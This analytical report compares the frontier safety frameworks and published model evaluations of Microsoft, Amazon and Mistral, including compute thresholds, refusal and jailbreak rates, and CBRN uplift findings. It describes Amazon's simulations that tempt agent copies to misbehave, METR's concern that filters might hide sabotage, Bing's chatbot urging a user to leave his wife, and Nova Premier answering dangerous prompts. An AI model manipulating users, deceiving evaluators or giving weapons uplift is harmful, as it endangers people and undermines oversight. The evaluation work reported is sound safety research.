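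Microsoft has set no thresholds for loss of control or manipulation. It is still researching how to test for them before deployment and how much risk to accept. For now, it seems that no test result in either area would oblige the company to hold back a model.

Microsoft can release a model rated Low or Medium under its ordinary rules for AI products. A model rated High needs security that can withstand most cybercrime groups and insiders, with measures such as encrypted weights and access only for core research, safety and security staff. For a model rated Critical, Microsoft promises its highest level of security, but it concedes that the methods need more work and lists only likely measures, such as tamper-resistant workstations. Other safeguards include training the model to refuse dangerous requests, monitoring for abuse and releasing first to trusted users.

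Microsoft then tests the model again, and the rating must fall to Low or Medium. If it finds a risk it cannot reduce enough, it promises to "pause development and deployment" until it can. This is a real commitment, but its weak point is that refusals count towards the rating. A model is rated Low on CBRN if it doesn't respond to questions about such weapons, so a capable model that reliably refused could pass. That may be reasonable while Microsoft runs the model on its own servers, but a customer who held the weights might be able to train the model to stop refusing.

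The executives in charge of Microsoft's AI governance, or their delegates, make the final decision, and nobody outside the company has a vote. They receive both sets of ratings and a recommendation, which must include an argument that the benefits outweigh the remaining risk. Microsoft promises to publish information about the model's capabilities, its limits, the relevant evaluations and its risk classification, except for hazardous or commercially sensitive details. The risk classification is the easiest of these to check, because it should be one of four words for each capability.

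### What changed after a year

| Subject | February 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Models to screen | Those that Microsoft's teams optimise for frontier capabilities or expect to have them, and any with more than 10^26 FLOP of pre-training | Those under the frontier rules of applicable laws, and substantial fine-tunes |
| Tracked capabilities | CBRN, cyberattacks, autonomy | The same, plus loss of control and manipulation |
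| Repeat of the screening | At least every six months | At least every six months |
| Repeat of the deeper assessment | At least every six months | After a material change in a deployed model's risk |
| Discussion of improvements to the framework | Every six months | At least every twelve months |
| Publication of revisions | On adoption, "where appropriate" | Within 30 days for material revisions |

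The new version has stricter rules about publishing changes and tracks more dangers, but Microsoft no longer has to assess a model in depth as often. Under the old rule, it repeated the in-depth assessment on a schedule. Now it has to do so only when something changes, such as customers gaining the ability to fine-tune the model. In the change log, Microsoft says this follows emerging industry standards, and it attributes the longer interval between reviews of the framework to regulatory obligations.

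The change of scope should bring in some models that the old compute trigger would have missed, because the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP is a tenth of Microsoft's old number. But the 2025 version also covered any model that a team was optimising for frontier capabilities, whatever its size. The new version drops that trigger, which depended on Microsoft's own intentions and was hard for an outsider to verify. A model too small for the legal definitions can now avoid the screening even if its makers are aiming for frontier capabilities.

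### MAI-Thinking-1 and the compute threshold

One example is MAI-Thinking-1, a reasoning model that Microsoft AI released in June 2026. It works through a problem at length before answering, and Microsoft AI built it mainly for mathematics, science and coding. Its technical report, *MAI-Thinking-1*, gives enough detail to estimate most of the training compute.

The usual estimate multiplies the number of parameters that the model uses for each token (a word or part of a word) by the number of tokens in training, and then by six. The six stands for two operations per parameter to process the token and four to work out how to adjust the model. MAI-Thinking-1 has 962 billion parameters but uses only 34.7 billion of them for any one token, because each token passes through a few of the model's many specialised parts. Microsoft AI trained it on 30 trillion tokens, then on 3.4 trillion and 150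 billion more in two later phases, for a total of 33.55 trillion:

6 × (34.7 × 10^9) × (33.55 × 10^12) ≈ 7 × 10^24 FLOP

This is about 70% of the EU's threshold and 7% of the 10^26 FLOP threshold in the California and New York laws. By this figure, the model's compute was too low to bring it into the framework under any of the three laws, so Microsoft did not have to screen it.

The estimate leaves out reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model practises tasks and training rewards its successes. The EU counts all training meant to improve a model's capabilities, so this stage should be included. It would have had to use 3 × 10^24 FLOP, or 43% of the compute used before it, to take MAI-Thinking-1 over the 10^25 threshold. Microsoft AI describes runs of thousands of steps for three specialist models, which it combined into one and trained again. It also reused reasoning that earlier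 models had produced in their own runs, which makes it harder to decide how much compute to count towards this model. The total was probably below 10^25, but the margin is too narrow to be sure.

The company could also have come under the AI Act without passing the threshold, since the European Commission can designate a model as a systemic risk based on its capabilities. But Microsoft AI writes that MAI-Thinking-1 "does not lead the field", so a designation seems unlikely.

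Under the 2025 version, whether Microsoft had to screen MAI-Thinking-1 would have depended on the team's aims, because the model fell far short of the old 10^26 trigger. The team set out to build what it calls a "hill-climbing machine" for continual improvement, which could plausibly count as optimising for frontier capabilities and so have required the screening. The revision removed the basis for that argument four months before the model came out. There is no evidence that Microsoft rewrote the scope with this model in mind, and its stated reason, alignment with the new laws, is plausible.

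### What Microsoft AI tested

Microsoft AI did publish a good deal about the general abilities of MAI-Thinking-1. The model scored 97.0% on a 2025 mathematics competition. On SWE-Bench Pro, a test of professional software engineering, it scored 52.8%, against 53.4% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests work at a computer's command line, it scored 46.0%, against 65.4% for Opus 4.6. These benchmarks test much the same abilities as the framework's screening. However, of the eight mathematics, science and coding benchmarks in the main comparison, only SWE-Bench Pro was still hard enough to meet Microsoft's 70% rule.

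The safety tests were also extensive, but most measured whether the model refuses. Microsoft AI compared how well MAI-Thinking-1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 declined harmful requests while still answering harmless ones in eight areas, including CBRN and cyber harm. MAI-Thinking-1 had the better balance in five, and CBRN was among its largest gains. Microsoft AI then tried about 9,500 jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards. The simplest kind succeeded 4.4% of the time, and the adaptive kind, which can develop over several turns, succeeded 26.8% of the time. The rates for GPT-5.4 and the two Claude models were broadly similar, though those models were tested with their providers' filters in place.

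Red teamers tested more than 2,170 scenarios during development, usually for five to ten turns each. Microsoft's separate AI Red Team and outside vendors also tested the model. They found, for example, that it would produce content in Yoruba, Khmer and Malay that it reliably refused to produce in English, and Microsoft AI added training data to close much of that gap. The finding is useful, and a company that only wanted to look careful could have left it out.

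None of this shows how much the model could help someone make a weapon if the safeguards failed. Microsoft AI calls structured tests of dangerous capabilities and uplift "out of scope for this release". Its internal red teaming also excluded agentic tool use, where a model carries out actions through software. The safety sections give no Low, Medium, High or Critical rating for any tracked capability. Microsoft may have run the screening privately, but the public record contains neither a rating nor an explanation of why the model didn't need one.

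Microsoft AI's minimum safety standard for release required every candidate model to pass a fixed set of safety tests without doing worse than the previous accepted version. The team based the pass mark on the best trade-offs between safety, helpfulness and quality that its current training methods could achieve, and deliberately avoided a fixed number. The framework's thresholds, by contrast, start from an unacceptable danger, at least on paper. A model could meet Microsoft AI's standard while being more dangerous than its predecessor, as long as it refused harmful requests at least as well.

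The framework probably didn't cover the model, in which case the missing ratings don't breach it. Whether Microsoft kept its White House commitments is harder to judge. If "current industry frontier" means the models of July 2023, the commitments clearly cover MAI-Thinking-1, and Microsoft had promised red teaming that gave attention to weapons uplift, tool use and self-copying. The published tests cover only part of that list. Microsoft could answer that the frontier has moved, or that its CBRN and cyber tests were a form of red teaming for those risks, and the wording allows both replies. This is not a proven breach, but the published dangerous-capability tests fall short of what a reader of the 2023 announcement might have expected.

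Microsoft AI's *MAI-thinking-1 model card* adds little. Six fields contain the sentence "The provider has not supplied this information": training time, output formats, supported languages, additional assets, the acceptable use policy and the public data summary. The wording is odd because Microsoft is both the provider and the seller. For safety and performance, the card refers readers to the technical report. The missing use policy matters most, because companies are supposed to report proper uses, among other things, under the White House text. However, that commitment concerns public releases, and the model was available only in private preview.

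### The cyber models and what came after them

Microsoft AI documented its next notable model better. MAI-Cyber-1-Flash, released on 27 July 2026, works inside MDASH, a Microsoft security system that combines several models, to find and patch software vulnerabilities. It uses 5 billion parameters per token. By the same formula, its training would have needed about 330 trillion tokens to reach 10^25 FLOP, about ten times as many as MAI-Thinking-1, so the EU's presumption almost certainly doesn't apply.

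Microsoft nevertheless ran a process very like the framework's. According to Microsoft AI's *MAI Cyber 1 Flash Model Card* (2026), the AI Red Team measured leading indicators of cyber capability, including malware generation and the development of complete exploits, on a network cut off from the internet. The team also ran automated attacks that drew on more than a million jailbreak conversations. Security experts then tried to draw out the model's full abilities in realistic workflows, and an independent third party, which the card doesn't name, also assessed the model. Microsoft limited access to approved customers.

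This suggests Microsoft is willing to test beyond what its framework requires when a model has an obvious dangerous use. But the card gives no framework rating. It reports the outside assessors found nothing of "critical severity", which leaves open whether they found anything serious below that level. It also doesn't connect the phrase to the framework's Critical level.

The benchmark results show why a rating would help. MAI-Cyber-1-Flash on its own scored zero in all three parts of ExploitGym, a test of writing working exploits. Inside MDASH, it raised the system's score on CyberGym, a test of analysing real vulnerabilities, from 88.4% to 95.95%. Microsoft AI's *Introducing MAI-Cyber-1-Flash inside MDASH* credits that score to the model working with GPT-5.4. Four competitors scored between 83.2% and 85.6%. A threshold for individual models may miss the risk here, because the small model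 looks harmless alone but is part of a very capable system.

The successor, MAI Cyber 2 Flash, came out on 17 November 2026. Microsoft AI's *Seven new world class models at scalable price-performance* (2026) claims that it beats GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship, on another cyber benchmark at less than 2% of the cost per task. If this is even roughly right, training compute is a poor guide to which of Microsoft's models need checking for cyber risk. The comparison is Microsoft's own, and The Indian Express' *Microsoft takes on OpenAI and Anthropic with cheaper AI models, flexible licensing* cautions that such claims rest on selected benchmarks.

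The same article reports that access to the new cyber model was initially limited to a small group of customers, and that Microsoft will license its models' weights to businesses that want to customise them. Licensing the weights is hard to reconcile with a High rating, under which Microsoft would normally restrict them to a few internal teams. So either Microsoft considers the models it licenses to be below High or it has not rated them, and a published rating would show which. Microsoft is also developing a general-purpose frontier model. If training it takes more than 10^25 FLOP, the screening will be compulsory, and the promise to publish a risk classification will be much harder to avoid.

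### OpenAI's models and the shared safety board

The framework largely does not cover the models that most of Microsoft's customers have used. Microsoft describes it as governing "first party frontier model development", meaning models that it builds itself. The framework covers a model from OpenAI or another supplier only if Microsoft fine-tunes that model with more than a third of its original training compute. If the supplier does not disclose that figure, Microsoft uses a third of 10^25 FLOP as the threshold. This is nearly half the total compute estimated for MAI-Thinking-1, and ordinary customisation would use far less.

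Other models are still checked through Microsoft's general AI governance programme, and OpenAI has its own framework. But the Seoul promise to halt covers deployment as well as development, and a company that sells another developer's model is deploying it in the ordinary sense of the word. Microsoft's framework doesn't specify what the company would do if it disagreed with OpenAI's assessment.

Microsoft and OpenAI once had a joint Deployment Safety Board, which was supposed to approve either company's releases of models above a certain capability level, such as GPT-4. In June 2024, Kevin Roose of The New York Times reported that Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, alleged Microsoft had tested an early GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India in late 2022 without the board's approval. Microsoft first denied that the tests had used GPT-4. It later confirmed that small trials had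 included results from an early version, and that the board had not reviewed them beforehand, although it approved them afterwards.

Bing's chatbot reached a wider public in February 2023. In a long conversation that month, it told Roose that it loved him and urged him to leave his wife. Microsoft said that very long sessions could confuse the model, and it limited users to five exchanges per session before gradually relaxing the cap. Both episodes came before July 2023, so neither could have breached the White House or Seoul commitments. The India trials are still relevant because Microsoft went ahead without the review body that already existed. The public learned of this only because a former OpenAI employee spoke to a journalist.

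### WizardLM-2 and the annual reports

In April 2024, after Microsoft had signed the White House commitments, a group of its researchers published the open-weight WizardLM-2 models and withdrew them within about a day. The researchers explained on X that they had accidentally missed toxicity testing, a required release step that checks for abusive or offensive output, and promised to put the models back once they had finished it. By then other people had downloaded the weights and were sharing copies, so the withdrawal could not undo the release.

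This probably wasn't a breach either, because the White House promises on testing covered only models more powerful than the frontier, and the researchers placed their largest model slightly behind the GPT-4 of the time. Still, Microsoft staff admitted that a model had been released without a test that the company's written rules required. The framework of the following year depends on the same kind of internal process.

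Microsoft has published an annual *Responsible AI Transparency Report* since May 2024 to show that process at work. The report describes the company-wide review system, including how teams identify and measure risks and when they bring in specialists. It can help establish that reviews exist, but only a model's own documents can show whether that model was reviewed before release and what rating it received. The documents for MAI-Thinking-1 give no rating.

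## Amazon's framework and its tests of the Nova models

Amazon has published verdicts on the dangerous capabilities of two of its models, Nova Premier and Nova 2 Lite, along with test scores and the conclusions of outside reviewers, while Microsoft has published no such verdict on MAI-Thinking-1. Amazon's framework is also shorter and simpler than Microsoft's, so it is easier to compare with what Amazon did.

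### The three thresholds

Amazon published its *Frontier Model Safety Framework* in February 2025 to meet its Seoul promise, after getting comments from METR. It sets one "critical capability threshold" for each of three dangers. In paraphrase:

| Danger | What a model at the threshold could do |
|---|---|
| CBRN weapons | Give a non-expert interactive, expert-level instruction, beyond what public research and tools offer, that would let them reliably produce and deploy such a weapon |
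| Cyberattacks | Help a moderately skilled attacker, such as someone with undergraduate-level knowledge, to discover new, high-value vulnerabilities and automate the exploits for them |
| Automated AI research | Take over entirely from human researchers, so that no people are needed to create and release new frontier models that carry severe risks |

These thresholds are high. The CBRN threshold concerns only people without expertise, so a model that helped a trained virologist create a new pathogen would not meet it. Microsoft would rate the same model High or Critical. A model could do most of a laboratory's AI research and still not meet the third threshold, which requires full automation. Amazon doesn't tie any threshold to a test score, so its evaluators have to judge whether the results amount to "material uplift".

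### When Amazon tests and who decides

Amazon promises to evaluate new frontier models during training and before deployment, and to test deployed models again before any major update that could meaningfully increase their abilities. Its framework sets no fixed interval for testing, and the main text doesn't define a frontier model.

The process has two stages. A "maximal capability evaluation" is meant to find the most that a model can do in each dangerous area. If the model meets a threshold, Amazon must add safeguards and then run a "safeguards evaluation" to see whether they work. If they don't, Amazon will not deploy the model until it has found better safeguards. These can include removing dangerous material from the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering prompts and answers, and protecting the model's weights.

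The tests Amazon lists are automated benchmarks, red teaming by experts, and uplift studies, in which researchers compare how well people perform a task with and without the model.

When a model crosses a threshold, the evaluation team reports it to the senior vice president responsible for developing the model, the chief security officer and the company's lawyers. Senior leaders approve the safeguards and make the final decision on release, and nobody outside Amazon has a say in either.

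METR's comparison showed that Amazon's framework includes no promise to halt development. This matters most for automated AI research, because a company could use a model that can do this research to build its successors without ever selling the model.

Amazon also promises to publish information about its safety and security evaluations "in connection with" each frontier launch, in documents such as model service cards. It does not promise to publish scores or a full report, and it sets no deadline in days.

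### No sign of a newer version

An April 2026 copy of the framework still had the February 2025 text, and there is no sign of a later version written for California or the EU. Amazon had promised to revisit the framework at least once a year and update it "as necessary". A review that changed nothing would satisfy that promise, so the old text doesn't show that Amazon skipped the review.

The old text of Amazon's framework would probably not satisfy California's SB 53 if the law applied to Amazon. According to the National Law Review, SB 53 requires a framework to also explain how the company governs internal use of its frontier models, which Amazon's thresholds don't address. Neither of Amazon's published evaluations gives a compute figure, so outsiders can't tell from them whether its models exceed the law's threshold. Amazon could have a European version of the framework that the public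 hasn't seen, because the EU's Code of Practice doesn't require full publication.

### The Nova Premier evaluation

Nova Premier was Amazon's most capable model when it came out in April 2025. That July, Amazon's own safety researchers released the first evaluation under the framework, *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (Krishna, Mehrabi and colleagues, 2025). They concluded that the model was below all three thresholds and safe to release.

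Nova Premier clearly outperformed the earlier Nova Pro on the biology and chemistry benchmarks, mainly in practical laboratory work. On ProtocolQA, where each question includes a laboratory procedure with a hidden error, the score rose from 0.34 to 0.48. Premier was only slightly better than Pro at recalling hazardous facts.

Amazon then hired Nemesys Insights, a firm that assesses CBRN risks, to examine the model's answers more closely. Nemesys chose 120 prompts, half on synthetic biology and half on microbiology and delivery systems, and three experts scored each answer without knowing the others' scores. Premier refused 17% of the prompts and partly deflected another 18%. It answered the other 78 directly, including 44 that the experts had said it should definitely refuse. Amazon's researchers report this as a 61% failure rate, which implies about 72 prompts in that category. The direct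 answers averaged 8.7 out of 10 for accuracy, 6.6 for completeness and 4.2 for safety risk, where lower is safer.

Nemesys concluded that Premier routinely showed a capability that was "necessary but not sufficient" to cross the biological threshold. This finding supports Amazon's verdict but is much less reassuring than the phrase "safe for public release". Amazon counts Premier's training to refuse among its safeguards, but that training failed on most of the worst questions. Krishna and colleagues promised more rigorous studies for later models but described no new safeguard in response.

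The Nemesys study was exploratory and covered only biology. The researchers list uplift studies among their methods, but Nemesys had no comparison group working without the model, so it was not an uplift study of the kind the framework describes.

To test Premier's ability to carry out cyberattacks, the researchers gave it 40 public "capture the flag" challenges, which involve breaking into a program or decoding a file to recover hidden text. Premier showed more security knowledge than Pro but solved no more of the challenges. Amazon's security staff also tried to get Premier to find flaws in old versions of open-source software and to write malware that would escape detection. They reported, without giving figures, that the model's refusals and content filters withstood these attempts.

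These results make it hard to tell what Premier could have done without its safeguards, which is what a maximal capability evaluation should measure. In one challenge, a filter stopped the model before it could finish an exploit. The researchers attributed several other failures to its cautious training rather than a lack of knowledge. If they are right, the tests mostly measured the safeguards. The case that Premier was below the threshold would be stronger if it lacked the skill, but then the researchers' explanation would be wrong.

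The AI research tests used RE-Bench, a set of engineering tasks such as repairing a damaged language model or speeding up a training script. Premier usually made a sensible plan but failed to carry it out. METR read the transcripts for six tasks, rescored the work, and found every solution either broken or well below the reference version. It agreed that Premier had not crossed the threshold, a plausible conclusion given how high the threshold is.

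Amazon also ran 100 simulations in which several copies of a model worked on a research goal while another AI system set up situations that might tempt them to misbehave. Other models judged the results:

| | Nova Pro | Nova Premier |
|---|---|---|
| Individual agents flagged for review | 17.4% | 32.2% |
| Scenarios with a flag | 33% | 56% |

Amazon reviewed the flagged behaviour and found that none of it crossed a threshold. METR saw no sabotage or strategic deception in the logs. But METR noted that content filters had been running, and recommended repeating some of the tests with the safeguards off in case the filters had hidden something.

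### The Nova 2 Lite evaluation

Amazon followed the same plan for its next model. *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (Krishna, Memelli and colleagues, 2026) reports that Nova 2.0 Lite was also below all three thresholds. The paper gives Lite's best result from its three reasoning settings, which is the right approach for finding the most a model can do.

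| Test | Nova 1 Pro | Nova Premier | Nova 2 Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP, hazardous knowledge in biology | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.82 |
| WMDP, hazardous knowledge in chemistry | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.71 |
| ProtocolQA, errors in laboratory procedures | 0.34 | 0.48 | 0.49 |
| BioLP-Bench, written answers about laboratory protocols | 0.11 | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| Virology Capabilities Test | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.29 |
| Cybench hacking challenges, no guidance | 2.5% | 2.5% | 10% |
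| Cybench hacking challenges, with guidance | 7.5% | 7.5% | 15% |

The most striking result is on a test about problems in complex virology experiments. Lite and Premier both scored above the 22.1% average of expert virologists with internet access. Answering written questions is far from making a virus in a laboratory, so this doesn't put either model over the threshold. The Premier report of July 2025 did not include this test, and readers learned Premier's score only from the report on its successor.

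Krishna and colleagues describe the hacking result as a 7.5% improvement, which understates it. Without guidance, Lite solved four of the 40 challenges, compared with one for each of the older models. With guidance, the success rate doubled. Lite was still a weak hacker, since the numbers are small and most of the gains came on easy challenges. In manual tests on Hack The Box, a platform that simulates company networks, testers found a marginal improvement in cloud security tasks and no material help for a moderately skilled attacker.

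This time Nemesys ran a much larger study, with nearly 800 participants. It found that Lite was below the "overall" CBRN threshold but provided meaningful uplift on radiological weapons, improving the scientific and technical parts of attack planning. Amazon responded by strengthening its filters and monitoring for those topics.

The researchers state that Lite was below the threshold for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, but they don't say this about radiological weapons on their own. Amazon's threshold refers to "a CBRN weapon", so meeting it for just one type should count as crossing it. Amazon could fairly answer that better planning is a long way from reliably producing and deploying a device. Readers can't check that answer because the report omits the size of the improvement, the tasks and the number of people in each group.

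On the RE-Bench tasks, Lite again planned well but made basic mistakes. In one task, it designed a language model but overlooked the need to train it. In a statement that Amazon printed in full, METR concluded that Lite did not cross the threshold for automated AI research. METR based this mainly on transcripts and scores that Amazon supplied. Amazon also gave METR information to rule out a severe underestimate of the model's abilities and to put an upper limit on how long Amazon could have used the model internally before releasing it. The report has no figures from the multi-agent simulations, so it is unclear whether the rise in flagged behaviour between Pro and Premier continued.

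### How much outsiders can check

Amazon chose the tests, its employees wrote both reports, and neither report states what score would have counted as a failure. Of the two outside reviewers, Nemesys covered only CBRN weapons and METR covered only automated AI research. Amazon's own security staff judged the cyber risk. Both reports nevertheless claim that external reviewers agreed the model was safe for public release. That claim is broader than METR's printed statement on Lite, which concerns only one threshold.

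The reports still contain much that outsiders can use. WMDP and Cybench are public benchmarks, so anyone with access to Nova 2 Lite can rerun them and dispute the results. The reports also include findings that a company interested only in its image would have left out, such as the 44 dangerous prompts that Premier answered and the radiological uplift from Lite. Amazon's low score on red teaming does not reflect either report, because Wang and colleagues stopped collecting evidence before they came out.

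eWeek's *Amazon Scales Back Nova AI Models as Premier Nears End of Life* (2026) reports that Amazon's cloud division scheduled Premier's end of life for 14 September 2026. After that date, outsiders have to rely on the published account of the model's tests, which makes the results harder to check.

Amazon also uses the Premier evaluation as evidence in its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), its response to an OECD questionnaire on AI risk. Many of the answers on severe risk refer the reader to the framework or the Premier report. Amazon cites Nemesys's work as independent verification but leaves out what Nemesys found.

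The OECD report is more useful on the other White House commitments. Amazon describes invisible watermarks in its image, video and speech models, and a $20 million programme with the US National Science Foundation on fairness in AI. It also mentions £5 million for alignment research led by the UK's AI Security Institute. These claims are specific enough for outsiders to follow up, though Amazon is again reporting on itself.

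### Release dates and report dates

| Model | Release | Detailed report on framework tests |
|---|---|---|
| Nova 1 Micro, Lite and Pro | December 2024 | None known; Pro's scores appear in later reports |
| Nova Premier | 30 April 2025 | July 2025 |
| Nova 2 Lite | 2 December 2025 | 27 January 2026 |
| Nova 2 Pro | December 2025 (preview) | None known |
| Nova 2 Omni | December 2025 (preview) | None known |
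| Nova 2 Sonic | December 2025 | None known |

The date for Nova 2 Lite comes from *Nova 2 Lite* (2026), a review by the Dublin research group AIAL that gave the model's public summary of training data a C+. Amazon published its detailed report on the model exactly eight weeks after the launch. Its report on Premier came more than two months after that model's launch.

Amazon's framework requires testing before deployment but calls for publication only in connection with the launch, so a late report doesn't prove that the tests were late. For Nova 2, Amazon met the publication requirement on launch day, at least in a basic form. *Amazon Nova 2*, the launch report, names the benchmarks for each danger and the outside reviewers for CBRN weapons and AI research. It concludes that the models were below every threshold but doesn't give scores. The report's release on launch day is good evidence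 that much of the testing was done before deployment.

In the launch report, Amazon wrote that its CBRN assessments were continuing and that the models posed no "elevated security risk", but it didn't mention radiological uplift, which appeared only in the January report. Amazon didn't date the 800-person study or the new filters in either document. If Nemesys had already found the uplift by launch day, Amazon's summary left out the most important result. If the finding came later, customers were using the model before Amazon had finished testing it and added the extra safeguards. Neither possibility is clearly a breach, because Amazon maintains that the model never reached the threshold.

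The July report on Premier doesn't date its tests either. Amazon presents them as the basis for the release decision, but outsiders can't verify that the tests came before it.

### Nova 2 Pro and the other models without a detailed report

Amazon released the first Nova models before the framework existed, so it had no duty under the framework to report on them. It left Nova 2 Sonic, a speech model, off its list of models tested under the framework. Whether Sonic belonged on the list depends on what counts as a frontier model, which Amazon doesn't define.

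The most important gap in Amazon's published test results is for Nova 2 Pro, which Amazon called its "most intelligent reasoning model" when it announced the Nova 2 family. According to the launch report, Amazon tested Pro in detail and involved outside reviewers, but it published only a summary, which probably meets the framework's loose wording. In January, Amazon's researchers made a firmer promise to publish safety reports on other Nova models as they became generally available. Pro had launched only as a preview, for customers of a service that cost $100,000 a year, according to *Amazon Steps Forward*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. The promise would not yet have applied to Pro, although some customers were already paying for access.

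The results for Lite are only a partial substitute. In Amazon's own comparison, the two models are close on scientific knowledge and far apart on tasks that involve acting through software:

| Benchmark | Nova 2 Lite | Nova 2 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond, graduate-level science | 79.6 | 81.4 |
| SWE-Bench Verified, fixing software | 53.6 | 61.5 |
| Terminal-Bench 1.0, work at the command line | 32.5 | 41.3 |
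| τ2-bench, telecom customer service using tools | 76.0 | 92.7 |

Lite's results are probably a fair guide to Pro's hazardous knowledge, but a much weaker guide to its ability in hacking or AI research, where coding and persistence matter most. Testing a less capable model can show that a danger already exists, but not that a more capable one is safe.

Omni has a weaker record than Pro. Amazon tested it under the framework but did not list it among the models that outside reviewers assessed. Omni was also a preview. In July 2026, Reuters' *Amazon winds down most flagship AI models in strategy overhaul* cited a Business Insider report that Amazon was winding down Omni and Premier to focus on a new frontier model.

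### Ergo and open weights

The team behind that effort released Ergo on 1 December 2026. Amazon (2026) calls it a "frontier open-weights model", so the framework should apply to it. In Amazon's tests, Ergo scored 74.2% on DeepSWE, a coding benchmark, slightly ahead of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, but it was well behind both on Amazon's private software engineering tasks.

Ergo uses 55 billion of its 1.1 trillion parameters for each token, according to Business Standard's *Amazon Ergo enters open-weight AI race with 1.1-trillion-parameter model*. By the formula applied earlier to MAI-Thinking-1, training on about 30 trillion tokens would take it past the EU's threshold. Microsoft used more than that for its model, so Ergo could plausibly exceed the threshold. Reaching California's threshold would take about 300 trillion tokens, which seems much less likely. If Ergo did pass California's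 threshold, Amazon would have had to publish a transparency report before deployment, as the California Legislature's analysis of SB 53 explains. That deadline is stricter than the one in Amazon's framework.

Anyone can download Ergo's weights, and the licence lets users modify and redistribute the model, subject to an acceptable use policy. This removes several of the safeguards the framework relies on. When Nemesys found that Nova 2 Lite helped with radiological attack planning, Amazon could improve the filters and monitoring on its own servers, but it can't do that for copies of Ergo running elsewhere. The maximal capability evaluation therefore matters much more for Ergo than it did for Nova, and it should include versions that testers have fine-tuned to stop refusing.

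## Mistral's Seoul promise and its duties under European law

Mistral has built much of its business on open weights, which Amazon came to late. METR listed no safety framework from Mistral in December 2025, and there was still no sign of one by early December 2026, almost 22 months after the deadline Mistral had accepted in Seoul. Mistral would have had good reason to announce a framework that was overdue, though it could have posted one among its legal pages without doing so.

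Mistral's documentation described Mistral Medium 3 as "frontier-class", according to Stanford CRFM's *Mistral Transparency Report*, an assessment by a Stanford University centre that grades AI developers on what they disclose. ConductAtlas' *EU AI Act General-Purpose AI Classification* quotes the same phrase from the model card for Medium 3.5. This is marketing language and may only mean that the models are close to the leaders, but it makes it harder for Mistral to claim an exemption because its models trail the frontier, which is its best excuse.

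### What Mistral took on by signing the Code

Mistral also signed the EU's Code of Practice, including its safety and security chapter. The chapter applies only to providers of models with systemic risks, which the European Commission describes as risks from the most advanced models.

The framework that such a provider sends to the EU AI Office must describe who oversees systemic risk, who owns it, who supports and monitors the work, and who provides assurance, according to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026). The company must also give those people enough staff, money, information and computing power.

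Since the Code doesn't require full publication, Mistral could have filed a complete framework with the AI Office in Brussels without publishing any of it. That would satisfy the Code but not the Seoul promise. The Seoul text lets companies withhold sensitive details, but that is hard to read as permission to withhold the whole document. If Mistral has already written a framework for the AI Office, it could publish an edited version with little extra work.

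It's also possible that Mistral has written nothing because it believes none of its models poses systemic risk. In that case, it may have complied fully with the chapter. Outsiders can't tell from the list of signatories which is true.

### Whether Mistral's models pass the EU threshold

The answer depends largely on training compute. Mistral disclosed none for Medium 3, according to Stanford CRFM, but it has published enough about its two latest Large models for a rough estimate. The formula applied earlier to Microsoft's model shows how many tokens Mistral would have needed to reach 10^25 FLOP. The number of chips gives a second check:

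| Model | Parameters used per token | Tokens needed to reach 10^25 FLOP | Training chips | Time needed to reach 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large 3 | 41 billion | About 41 trillion | 3,000 Nvidia H200s | About 96 days |
| Large 4 | 49–52 billion | 32–34 trillion | 3,800 Nvidia Grace Blackwells | About 30 days |

The times are based on assumed sustained speeds of 4 × 10^14 operations per second for each H200 and 10^15 for each Grace Blackwell chip, roughly 40% of their rated speeds at 16-bit precision. Mistral hasn't confirmed these speeds, so the estimates could easily be off by half.

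Large 4 probably passed the threshold. A month on that cluster would have been enough, and developers often train flagship models for longer. If Mistral used as many tokens as Microsoft did for MAI-Thinking-1, Large 4 would be almost exactly at 10^25 before counting reinforcement learning. Large 3 is less certain, because it would have needed more than three months on its cluster.

The Commission can also designate a model as posing systemic risk for reasons other than compute. Mondaq's *New Era Of Compliance In The EU For Large General-purpose AI Models* lists several factors that can affect this risk, including access to tools, how the company releases the model, whether users can remove its safeguards, and the model's ability to find and exploit software vulnerabilities. These factors closely fit Large 4, which is downloadable and which Mistral promotes for security work.

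The classification matters more for an open-weight developer than for a closed one. A free and open-source licence can exempt a model from the Act's ordinary documentation duties, but not if the model poses systemic risk, as Digital Watch's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* explains. So a small difference in compute could decide whether Mistral must give the AI Office very little or a full framework with tests and safeguards.

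The timing of enforcement also differs between Mistral's models. The Commission couldn't yet fine Mistral over Large 3 when it came out, but Large 4 arrived two months after enforcement began. Enforcement starts only in 2027 for models that were already on the market when the rules took effect, such as Medium 3, according to SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025).

### What Mistral published with its models

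| Model | Release | Open weights | Published safety results | Outside safety tests before release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium 3 | May 2025 | No | None | None disclosed |
| Large 3 | December 2025 | Yes | None known | None known |
| Small 4 | March 2026 | Yes | None known | None known |
| Medium 3.5 | 2026 | Yes | None known | None known |
| Large 4 | October 2026 | Yes | Refusal of malicious cyber requests | Red teaming by security firms, partners and state authorities |

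The record is clearest for Medium 3, because Stanford checked it item by item. Mistral scored zero on all nine indicators about risks and safeguards, including those on the results of risk tests, the names of outside evaluators and the effect of safety training. It also scored zero on risk thresholds, but got a point for describing how it protects model weights from theft.

A company could earn some of those points without good safety practices. Stanford would have given Mistral the point on outside evaluation before release if Mistral had disclosed that nobody outside had tested the model, and the point on thresholds if it had disclosed that it used none. Mistral therefore got zeros because it disclosed too little to be judged, which doesn't prove that it did no testing.

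Large 3 came with a model card and the permissive Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone use and modify the model. NVIDIA's page for it, *mistralai / mistral-large-3-675b-instruct-2512*, refers readers to Mistral's card for benchmark scores but lists the training and testing data as undisclosed. NVIDIA's *Mistral Small 4 119B A6B* also lists the method of collecting training data as undisclosed. On both pages, NVIDIA tells businesses to do their own additional testing before deploying the model. This wording is standard, but the businesses have little published safety work to build on.

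### Mistral Large 4

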